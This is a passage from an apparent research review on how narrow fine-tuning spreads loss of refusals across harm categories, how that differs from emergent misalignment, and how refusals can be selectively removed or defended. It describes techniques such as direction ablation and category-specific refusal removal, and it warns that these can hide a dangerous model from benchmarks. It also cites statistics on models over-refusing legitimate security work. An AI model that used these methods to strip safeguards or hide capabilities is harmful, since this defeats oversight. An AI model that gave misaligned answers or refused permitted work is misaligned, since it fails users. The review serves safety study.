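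However, in the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next word levelled off at only around 0.5. That makes the limit about C, which is too loose to explain why training would neglect the later words. The probabilities did rise sharply after the first few words, so the argument may still hold in a weaker form.

Later fine-tuning seems to change the model's predictions for the same few opening words. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the start of its answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. They then tried a training method that kept the probabilities of the first five word fragments close to their original values. The rate of harmful answers ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, which is strong evidence that the opening matters.

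If refusals of fraud, malware and self-harm requests all begin with the same words, making those words less likely could end refusals in every category. But this isn't inevitable, because a network could learn to begin with a helpful answer after fraud requests and still begin with "I cannot" after malware requests. In the simple model, the refusal score would control the opening, and the spread would still depend on how much the two categories' representations have in common.

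Refusals can also fail after the opening words. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful cybersecurity examples and tested it on 110 HarmBench requests. For 32 of them, the model still assigned at least 90% probability to opening with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases it began to refuse and then gave harmful content. A model's first words are therefore an unreliable measure of whether it still refuses harmful requests.

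A model trained in another way may not have such shallow safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety alignment as shallow, but presents a model trained to assess the user's intent before deciding how to respond. That training affects the whole assessment, most strongly around the decision. The decision could still be a weak point shared by all categories, because it largely determines the rest of the answer. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, and it refused less often in nearly every category after the fake news training.

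### Whether a general change is easier to learn

The effects of narrow training may also spread because a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued this in 2026 about emergent misalignment. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found that models learned general misalignment much more easily than misalignment limited to the training topic, as measured by efficiency and stability.

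The simple model shows how a general change could be more efficient. To lower A's score by 1, the smallest possible change in the weights has length 1/|x_A|. If the weight on u has to stay the same, the smallest change has length 1/|v_A|.

| Trained category | Smallest change of any kind | Smallest change that leaves u alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive (\|v_A\|² = 1.0) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Generic (\|v_A\|² = 0.1) | 1.29 | 3.16 |

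The narrow change has to be only 22% larger than the general one for the distinctive category, but almost two and a half times as large for the generic category. In both cases, training that follows the steepest path will make the general change unless something in the data or the reward discourages it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and was substantially better aligned on other topics. This is weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, because none of the schedules steered training toward one.

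Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a single general change. For 12 combinations of model and training set, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This is probably somewhat inflated, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result.

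The directions associated with misalignment also differed between training sets. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. These results fit the simple model, in which spread depends on how similar two requests are, better than the idea that any narrow training produces the same change.

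The argument about general changes only partly applies to refusals. A general loss of refusals may be even easier to learn than general misalignment, because the model only has to stop doing something it does in much the same way for many requests, rather than learn to give malicious advice on new topics. But a general change isn't always easier to learn. When Mushtaq and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B unlearn its cybersecurity refusals, it kept nearly all its physical safety refusals, although their main training method included nothing to protect those refusals.

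## Is the spread of harmful compliance the same thing as emergent misalignment?

The two can happen separately, although they sometimes overlap. When harmful compliance spreads, a model answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. An emergently misaligned model gives malicious or deceptive answers to harmless prompts. For example, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice. When they told it they were bored, it suggested street racing at night.

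### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. A model trained on secure code showed no such misalignment, so training on code alone can't be the cause.

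The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight open-ended questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked these questions after seeing the answers, because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% rate on 48 questions fixed in advance is a better guide to how often the model misbehaved.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23 percentage points. Of the 12 open models they then tried, two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three in just one. Models seem to lose their refusals at much smaller sizes. After the fake news training, all 15 models answered most harmful requests, though none had more than 20 billion parameters. Part of this gap comes from the training data, because insecure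 code is a weak trigger. With other training sets, another team produced 40% misaligned answers in a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Models trained to answer every request

According to Orgad and colleagues, Betley's team had already observed that complying with harmful requests seems distinct from emergent misalignment. The most informative figures come from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had left safety-related requests and refusals out of this model's training data, then used a reward model to train it to answer every request. If willingness to comply were enough to cause emergent misalignment, this model should have been broadly malicious.

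It wasn't. On 44 questions from Betley's team, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, and these fell into a few narrow areas. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a personal problem. Most of the others were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

The 7% is close to the 6% that Betley's team found after training on insecure code, although the questions differed and Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader. Two quite different models can therefore have similar rates. The helpful-only model's bad answers resembled material it had learned to provide on request, including cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. So training a model to comply can lead it to produce some harmful content unasked, but this looks more like trained content appearing in the wrong context than like general malice.

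Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. Both versions became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. For example, when a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The helpful-only model had few refusals to lose, so losing them can't be what made it malicious. This is the strongest evidence that the spread of harmful compliance and emergent misalignment have at least partly different causes.

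Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded an ordinary and a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, or for insecure code. Both became misaligned in many of these subjects, but the helpful-only version was substantially worse. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If so, safety training would give some protection against emergent misalignment, even though a lack of safety training doesn't cause it.

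As in the fake news experiment, a score was enough to change behaviour well beyond the training topic, although it carries far less information than a written example.

### Features for malicious characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared how active each feature was on the test questions before and after training on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

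The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

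One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Malicious or sarcastic characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the model's features for those characters, and the model starts to show their other behaviour too. This fits the reasoning of the retrained o3-mini models, where references to a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared.

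The toxic persona feature may also be linked to harmful compliance. It is strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, especially those that ask the model to play a character. But such prompts often describe a character who ignores rules, and the feature may just be responding to that description, so its activity doesn't show that it causes the model to comply.

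Emergent misalignment may have several parts. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did increase them. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

### Measuring both in the same models

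Domingues and colleagues measured misalignment and refusals together. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested eight kinds of behaviour, leaving out test questions on the training topic. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0.5 means the behaviour increased by half the maximum possible amount. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

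| Model | Shift in deception | Shift in dangerous content | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.64 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.45 | 0.28 | −4.1 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.08 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.11 | +3.8 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.43 | 0.03 | +0.9 points |

Gemma-4-31B shows the clearest separation between the two outcomes. It became more deceptive but hardly more willing to produce dangerous content, and it refused about as often as before. The shift in deception is smaller than it looks, because the models' starting rates were already between 46% and 70%. From those rates, a shift of 0.43 is a rise of about 13 to 23 percentage points. Some of the training sets also contain wrong answers for the model to learn, and the test measures deception against known facts, so part of the rise may be a general habit of answering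 wrongly.

Ministral showed both outcomes. Its dangerous content increased as much as its deception, even though its refusal rate fell by only six points. A model can give more harmful answers while refusing almost as often if it replaces safe answers with harmful ones. The refusal rate may also have fallen more on dangerous requests than it did overall. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may instead reflect a general loss of ability.

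Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, likewise found that making Qwen2.5-14B misaligned did little to change how it handled the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The model became harmful mainly in its answers to harmless questions.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether harmful compliance and emergent misalignment share a mechanism by setting some of a model's weights to zero before fine-tuning. When they removed the weights that most help a model produce harmful answers to harmful requests, later training on bad medical, sports or financial advice still usually led to emergent misalignment. Removing weights chosen for their role in emergent misalignment reduced it far more, often even when the researchers had found those weights using a different subject. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. This is good evidence that harmful compliance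 and emergent misalignment depend on different weights. However, the experiment doesn't directly compare misalignment with refusal, because the harmful-answer weights affect how the model produces the answer rather than whether it refuses.

### Why the shared name can mislead

Mushtaq and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for the loss of refusals outside the category they trained the models on. They didn't test the models with open-ended harmless questions like those Betley's team asked, so their results show that Mistral and Qwen became less cautious but don't show whether they became malicious.

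A clinic that retrains a model to give medical advice needs to test separately whether the model will now help with fraud and whether it will give patients malicious advice, because a model can develop either problem without the other. Gemma-4-31B would have passed a check of its refusal rate after becoming more deceptive, and the helpful-only GPT-4o complied with nearly any request without being broadly malicious.

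Using one name for both problems also encourages people to apply findings about one to the other. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. But fine-tuning on other harmless data weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who used harmless data to repair emergent misalignment might make the model more compliant with harmful requests.

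### Misalignment across topics and tasks

Emergent misalignment also spreads unevenly. To separate a prompt's topic from the task it sets, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 training sets. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one set at a time and tested each model on all 12 sets and on prompts covering 29 topics.

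Misalignment spread readily across topics but less readily across tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tended to tutor badly in finance, but was less likely to write a misaligned critique. Advice and tutoring were an exception. Misalignment in one transferred strongly to the other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

Part of this pattern may come from the test prompts, since a request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request for a summary. The researchers found that prompts with more room for a harmful answer produced more misalignment. In a related experiment, they trained one model to imitate another that was misaligned on medical tutoring. The imitating model gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring prompts, 75% of medical advice prompts and 26% of requests for sports summaries. Transfer alone wouldn't predict a higher rate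 for advice than for tutoring, the original task.

To control for such differences, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which they could set how similar any two topics or tasks were. Changing the task still reduced the spread more than changing the topic did. The artificial data contained nothing harmful, so this result is evidence about how the effects of fine-tuning spread in general, not about malice in particular.

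The finding may help relate the two outcomes, because harm categories are a little like topics. Requests for fraud and for malware concern different subjects, but complying with either means going along with something the model should decline, so compliance would probably spread easily between them. Answering a lonely or bored user is a different task, and training on harmful requests would probably affect it less. This is only an analogy, because Askin and colleagues didn't study refusals, but it fits the helpful-only GPT-4o, which complied with harmful requests broadly but volunteered harm in only a few areas.

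### Repair and answer length

Several studies found emergent misalignment easy to reverse or avoid. Askin and colleagues brought it close to zero with good answers from almost any of their 12 combinations of topic and task. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training, after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. But they considered a stopping point safe if the model showed no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code, so some of these models may have been slightly misaligned.

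Rao and colleagues found that a repair for misalignment can look more durable than it is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice made the repaired model misaligned again.

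Rao and colleagues go further in the abstract, writing that rapid repair itself largely disappeared once they controlled answer length. The paper's results better support the narrower conclusion that the protection didn't last. They reproduced emergent misalignment, so their work doesn't show that it is an illusion. They tested one model, mostly on one dataset. Similar checks on answer length would make the other repair results more convincing.

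### How far one explanation can go

One possible explanation for both the spread of harmful compliance and emergent misalignment is that narrow training erodes the effects of safety training. Jeremiah Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that this is how training on insecure code leads to broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's results are compatible with this explanation, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60), although those models also had more alignment to lose.

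Erosion of safety training explains lost refusals better than it explains malice. If erosion were the whole explanation, a misaligned model should behave much like the base model from before safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question, on sets of 320 and 1,414 questions, and found a weak correlation averaging about 0.30, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. Erosion also has trouble explaining the helpful-only GPT-4o, which became broadly misaligned without having had safety training to lose. Its training as a helpful assistant could still have eroded, but that would be a different kind of loss.

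The persona account has the opposite weakness. It was built to explain malice, but it could be extended to compliance. Qi and colleagues' obedient persona made models comply with harmful requests, so perhaps training on such requests strengthens an obedient character, while training on bad advice strengthens a malicious one. The two changes would then be different but have the same kind of explanation. But this explanation could fit any result, because researchers can nearly always name a character that matches the behaviour they found. The account would be more convincing if researchers identified the features for an obedient character in advance and showed that steering with them led to compliance without malice.

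The most plausible similarity between harmful compliance and emergent misalignment is that both spread through features the training examples share with other inputs, as in the simple model of refusal. But the features can differ. For harmful compliance, they affect whether the model goes along with a request, and for emergent misalignment, they affect what sort of answer it gives to anyone.

Researchers could test this directly by asking Betley's open-ended questions of models that lost their refusals through training on a single category, such as the ones Russinovich and colleagues trained on the fake news request. If these models gave ordinary answers, or volunteered harm in only a few areas as the helpful-only GPT-4o did, that would confirm that compliance can spread widely without malice. If they told a user who needed money to rob a bank, the spread of compliance and emergent misalignment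 would have much more in common than current evidence suggests.

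## Can refusals be removed in one category and kept in the rest?

Researchers have removed refusals in one harm category in some models, but those models usually lost some refusals in other categories too. The same method can work on one model and fail on another. Even where it works, the model often stops refusing only requests similar to those the researchers used, rather than all requests in the category.

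### Legitimate uses and dangers

Much of the demand for removing refusals in just one category comes from security work. People who defend a network have to study malware and look for weaknesses, so their requests often resemble an attacker's. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to scan a private codebase for vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in. Refusals in this area can block some defenders while failing to stop attackers who disguise their intent.

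In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 responded to 12.2% of them with a refusal or a vague answer. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% for malware analysis.

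Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't, perhaps partly because people mention it when a task looks risky. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the authorisation, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they retried only the refused requests, the rate couldn't have risen, so some of the drop may be chance.

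Many defenders were still getting high refusal rates from newer models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI now offers program members two levels of access: GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity safeguards that surround the model, and a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its outer safeguards and 2.0% without them, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't measure whether GPT-5.6-Cyber still refuses harmful requests in other categories.

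In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a newer security model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a few approved customers would have access at first because of concerns about misuse.

Medical assistants are the other common example. Mushtaq and colleagues argue that retraining a model for each use costs too much, which makes a narrow change to a finished model attractive. Developers can also design a model so that its refusals switch off by category, but a clinic that starts from someone else's model may not have that option. The main attempts at single-category removal targeted physical safety, cybersecurity and weapons, so the evidence for medical advice is indirect.

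The same ability could also help someone hide a dangerous model. Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) warn in *REPIT* that a model could answer questions about weapons of mass destruction and still score as safe on general tests. An average score can easily hide this. If a model went from refusing every request to complying with every request in one of a benchmark's 44 equally sized categories, its overall attack success rate would rise by only 2.3 percentage points. Siu and colleagues note that existing methods already remove refusals more completely, so the main new danger is concealment.

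### Protecting other categories during training

Physical safety training had weakened many other refusals in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To contain this spread, Mushtaq and colleagues repeated the training with refusals from the other categories mixed in. The table gives the refusal rates for two of those categories and for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Physical safety (trained) | Cybersecurity | Bias | Harmless requests |
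|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 94% | 67% | 96.5% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 26% | 17% | 45% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning with retained refusals | 28% | 99% | 96% | 11.5% |
| Unlearning alone | 37% | 10% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| Unlearning with retained refusals | 41% | 69.5% | 56.5% | 38% |
| Qwen, original | 98% | 93% | 100% | 51.5% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 13% | 5% | 34.5% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning with retained refusals | 16% | 75% | 85% | 21% |
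| Unlearning alone | 18% | 13% | 62% | 10.5% |
| Unlearning with retained refusals | 16% | 55% | 70% | 18% |

The fine-tuned Mistral came closest to separating refusals by category. Retaining refusals raised its refusal rate by 82 points in cybersecurity but by only two in physical safety. This difference would not have been possible if a single disposition controlled refusals in both categories. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before, so it had not become more cautious about everything.

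The model's cybersecurity refusal rate rose from 67% to 99%, so it learned new refusals as well as keeping old ones. The retained cybersecurity refusals probably came from the same benchmark as the test requests. If so, the model may have learned to refuse the kind of request in that benchmark, and it could refuse other cybersecurity requests less often.

Unlearning restored less of the lost safety. Mistral regained all its cybersecurity refusals but less than a third of the bias score it had lost. Its refusal rate for medical and legal advice rose from 17% to 26%, still below the original 46%. One possible reason is that unlearning lowers the probability of the same refusal wording that the retained examples make more likely. Fine-tuning also teaches the model a different answer for physical safety requests, which may make them easier to separate from the rest.

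Qwen's refusals recovered only partly with both methods. After fine-tuning with retained refusals, it still had a spread ratio of 0.22 for cybersecurity, down from 1.04 without them. Toxicity refusals recovered from 62% to 85%, short of the original 100%. With unlearning, privacy refusals stayed at 25%, below the original 32%.

Fine-tuning with retained refusals protected refusals better than unlearning did, but it also reduced general ability more. The original Qwen scored 71.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Its score fell to 65.5% after harmful fine-tuning alone and to 63.0% after fine-tuning with retained refusals, so most of the loss came from the harmful fine-tuning. With unlearning, Qwen scored 70.2%.

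Mushtaq and colleagues tried several mixtures and reported the best results, which may make the method look more reliable than it is. They also tested only two small models. But retained refusals helped both models with both methods, especially for cybersecurity, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Weapons requests and the part they share with other harms

Siu and colleagues separated categories without training, using a method called RepIt. They calculated a refusal direction for one target, such as biological weapons, and compared it with the directions for 21 other harm categories. They then subtracted part of what the target's direction shared with the others and ablated the remaining direction. RepIt resembles calculating a category residual, but it keeps some of the shared part because subtracting all of it could leave too little to affect refusals.

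One study tested removing refusals in three target categories (biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks). It used five open models with about 4 to 24 billion parameters, from the GLM, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The modified models gave harmful answers to 40% to 70% of the target requests and to about 10% of other harmful requests.

The 10% is partly by design, because the researchers adjusted each direction to keep harmful answers to other requests below that level on a separate set. The number of target refusals they could still remove within that limit is more informative. Harmful answers also stayed at about 10% on four general benchmarks not used to find the directions.

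Without the subtraction, the target's direction also weakened refusals of many other harms. This spread was greater in the 9- and 24-billion-parameter models than in the 4-billion-parameter ones, but size may not be the cause, because the five models come from different families. In the Llama-based model, the original directions for chemical weapons and cyberattacks were so specific that the method subtracted nothing.

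To find out why the method worked, Siu and colleagues ablated each component separately. Ablating the average direction of the other 21 categories made the models comply with weapons requests, even though that direction contained no information from those requests. Ablating the part they had subtracted from the weapons direction had the same effect. Each ablation removed weapons refusals at least as well as ablating the original weapons direction.

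This is hard to explain if the models learned to refuse weapons requests as a separate skill. The component that remained after the subtraction was less effective, but it still removed many weapons refusals and left most others in place. Weapons refusals therefore seem to depend on both a large shared component and something more specific.

However, the remaining component was not purely specific to one category, because the researchers had subtracted only part of the overlap. It could have weakened all refusals slightly and eliminated only the weakest ones. If the models were already less firm in refusing long, technical weapons requests, those refusals would disappear first even without a separate mechanism for weapons. Researchers could test this by checking whether removing refusals about biological weapons leaves refusals about chemical weapons in place, and vice versa.

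The change also did not extend to the whole category. Models modified to answer cyberattack requests still refused requests for malware, and models modified to answer weapons requests appeared safer on HarmBench's questions about the same subject. Siu and colleagues attribute the weapons result to differences in what the two sets of questions cover.

Removing refusals for only some requests within a subject makes a dangerous model harder to detect, because even a test on the right subject may miss the requests it answers. It is also a drawback for legitimate users, because a security model that helps with one kind of task and refuses a similar one is unreliable.

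The success rates are also weak evidence of how useful the answers would be. Siu and colleagues used a moderation model to judge the answers, and it could count an answer as harmful even when its facts were wrong. They found at least one such case in Qwen's answers about biological weapons.

### Kimi K2 and 23 other models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, tested single-category removal on a much larger scale. They work for Cracken AI, which has a commercial interest in the result because it wants models for authorised attacks on computer systems. They permanently ablated a cybersecurity refusal direction from the weights of 24 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

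The largest model was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers tested it on their own requests and on a set compiled from established benchmarks. The spread ratios in the table use the fall in cybersecurity refusals as the figure for the trained category, although the method involves no training.

| Test set | Category | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Spread ratio |
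|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own | Cybersecurity (target) | 100% | 7% | – |
| | Explicit content | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| | Misinformation | 100% | 88% | 0.13 |
| | Violence | 100% | 75% | 0.27 |
| | Illegal goods | 100% | 56% | 0.47 |
| | Privacy violation | 100% | 44% | 0.60 |
| Established benchmarks | Cybercrime (target) | 88% | 51% | – |
| | Illegal activities | 91% | 85% | 0.16 |
| | Copyright | 50% | 40% | 0.27 |
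| | Chemical and biological | 100% | 88% | 0.32 |
| | Harassment and bullying | 88% | 74% | 0.38 |
| | Misinformation | 98% | 74% | 0.65 |

On the company's own test, Kimi K2 lost nearly all its cybersecurity refusals but also more than half of its privacy refusals. The refusal rate fell by 93 percentage points for cybersecurity and 56 for privacy, less than a twofold difference, so the 13-fold selectivity ratio that Hadetskyi and colleagues report overstates the separation.

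On the established benchmarks, the method removed a much smaller share of the target category's refusals, but its selectivity was similar. The average spread ratio over the other five categories is 0.29 on the company's test and 0.36 on the benchmarks. The researchers found that modified models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to find the direction. As with the weapons requests, they had removed refusals from only part of a category.

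The company tested each of the other categories with at most 32 requests, and explicit content with at most 16. Even if a model refuses all 16, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate extends down to 81%. The exact order of the categories is therefore uncertain, but the difference between cybersecurity and explicit content is too large to be chance.

The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that can count a refusal in different words as compliance. Some of Kimi K2's apparent compliance could be evasive answers like those Khindkar and Povarova found in Gemma-2-9B.

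Kimi K2 was also an exception, the only one of the 24 models in which refusals fell clearly more for cybercrime than for every other category. The researchers obtained this result first and then tested the other models to see what made it possible, so it doesn't indicate how often the method works. The method was also somewhat selective on Gemma-3-12B, whereas Phi-4-mini lost refusals in every category and Mistral-Large lost none.

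Across all 24 models, the attempt to remove refusals for cybercrime lowered them by an average of 15.5 points. Refusals fell further for misinformation, by 22.3 points. They also fell by 14.0 points for harassment, 13.3 for chemical and biological requests, 12.3 for illegal activities and 8.2 for copyright. The average fall in these five other categories was 0.90 times the fall for cybercrime, so on average the attempt weakened refusals in the other categories almost as much as in the target.

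Part of the reason may be that the researchers used the same data and procedure for every model. Their early attempts with less carefully targeted data removed refusals in every category, so adapting the procedure to each model might separate the categories better. They note that other tools can remove refusals from models on which their method worked poorly, but only across all categories.

Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that some categories take less effort to unlock. This fits the large, unintended fall in misinformation refusals. It doesn't fully explain the results for Kimi K2, where misinformation refusals held up much better than cybersecurity refusals on the company's own test.

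### Does safety training determine the outcome?

Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that the method of safety training best predicts how many refusals a model loses. Refusals fell by a median of about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers report falls of 5 to 8 points for models trained with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same request.

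Results from two Qwen models contradict this. The study lists both under the same reinforcement learning method, but refusals fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. Both figures are outside the reported range, and the gap between them is larger than the typical gap between the two training methods. The drop also varied widely among Google's models under a single method, from about 48 points in Gemma-3-1B to about 13 in Gemma-3-27B.

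The comparison also can't separate the effects of training methods from those of developers. All six models listed under group relative policy optimisation are Qwen3 models, and only three models, from two developers, used direct preference optimisation without another preference-training method. An apparent difference between methods could come from the developers' data or how much safety training they did.

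Even a reliable predictor of the total loss of refusals wouldn't show whether the loss was limited to one category. A model can lose many refusals because its cybersecurity refusals are easy to separate from the rest or because all its refusals are lost together. The study classifies Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini as highly susceptible, but neither is among its examples of selective removal.

### Which categories are easiest to separate?

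Cybersecurity refusals may be unusually easy to remove without affecting other categories. Hadetskyi and colleagues calculated refusal directions for six categories in five of their models and averaged the cosine similarities. The similarity between cybersecurity and the other categories ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, the lowest in the comparison. The highest was 0.94, between illegal goods and violence.

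Ablating one direction leaves 1 − c² of the signal along another, where c is the cosine between them. Ablating the cybersecurity direction would therefore leave 51% to 69% of the signal for the other categories, which might be enough to keep many refusals. Ablating the violence direction would leave only 12% of the signal for illegal goods. On this simple calculation, removing refusals about violence while keeping those about illegal goods would be much harder than what the researchers attempted with cybersecurity.

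But distinct directions aren't enough to make removal selective. The five models did not include Kimi K2 or Gemma-3-12B, the two the study singles out as selective, and the method had almost no effect on two of the five. Using the same average for harmless requests also tends to raise the similarities. The figures are more useful for comparing pairs of categories than for predicting the result in a particular model.

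### Evidence for a partly shared mechanism

Mushtaq and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence against a single disposition to refuse harmful requests. One version of Mistral, fine-tuned to answer cybersecurity requests, refused 7.5% of those requests and 75% of physical safety requests. Another version, fine-tuned on physical safety with retained refusals, refused 99% of cybersecurity requests and 28% of physical safety requests.

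Differences in how firmly the model refuses in each category can't explain this reversal. If the model had only one tendency to refuse, and cybersecurity refusals were the first to weaken, they should have weakened first in both versions. Qwen shows the same reversal between the version that unlearned cybersecurity refusals and the version fine-tuned on physical safety with retained refusals.

Mistral and Qwen could have learned to separate the categories during this training. This is less of a concern for Kimi K2 and the five models in Siu and colleagues' study, because the researchers took the directions from intact models and didn't train those models further. Any distinction the edits used must already have been in the models. However, nobody has shown the reverse in Kimi K2, for example by removing its refusals about violence while keeping those about cybersecurity.

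The evidence does not fit a fully separate refusal skill for each category either. If the skills were separate, a direction drawn from other harms would not have unlocked weapons requests. The average ratio of 0.90 across 24 models also suggests that the shared part usually dominates unless researchers work to avoid it. A partly shared mechanism explains both why refusals can be removed in one category alone and why trying to do so often damages refusals in others.

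## Which defences limit the spread, and which make use of it?

The most effective defences during and after fine-tuning rely on the same spread that causes the damage. If whoever controls the training adds a few examples of refusals, sometimes only one, this can protect or restore refusals in many harm categories. Defences built into released weights are weaker, because an attacker can keep training until they fail. Safeguards outside the model avoid the spread, but they only work while the provider keeps the weights private.

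### Before release

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how other people train it, so any protection has to be in the weights already. More of the usual safety training doesn't seem to help. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on refusals of 10,000 harmful questions. After they trained it on harmful answers, it became at least as harmful as a model without the extra refusals.

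Their own method tries to make harmful answers hard to relearn. It minimises

loss = ℓ_harmless + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_harmful

Here ℓ_harmless is the model's error on harmless text, ℓ_noise measures how far its activations for harmful text are from random noise, and ℓ_harmful is its error in predicting harmful answers. The minus sign means training increases this last error. α and β set the balance between the three terms.

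The method can only protect against unforeseen harms if different harms share something in the model's activations. To test this, the researchers left five categories out of the defence, including crime, privacy and violence, then attacked the model with 1,000 harmful examples from those categories. The defence still protected the model in these categories. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14, while an undefended one scored between 0.40 and 0.81.

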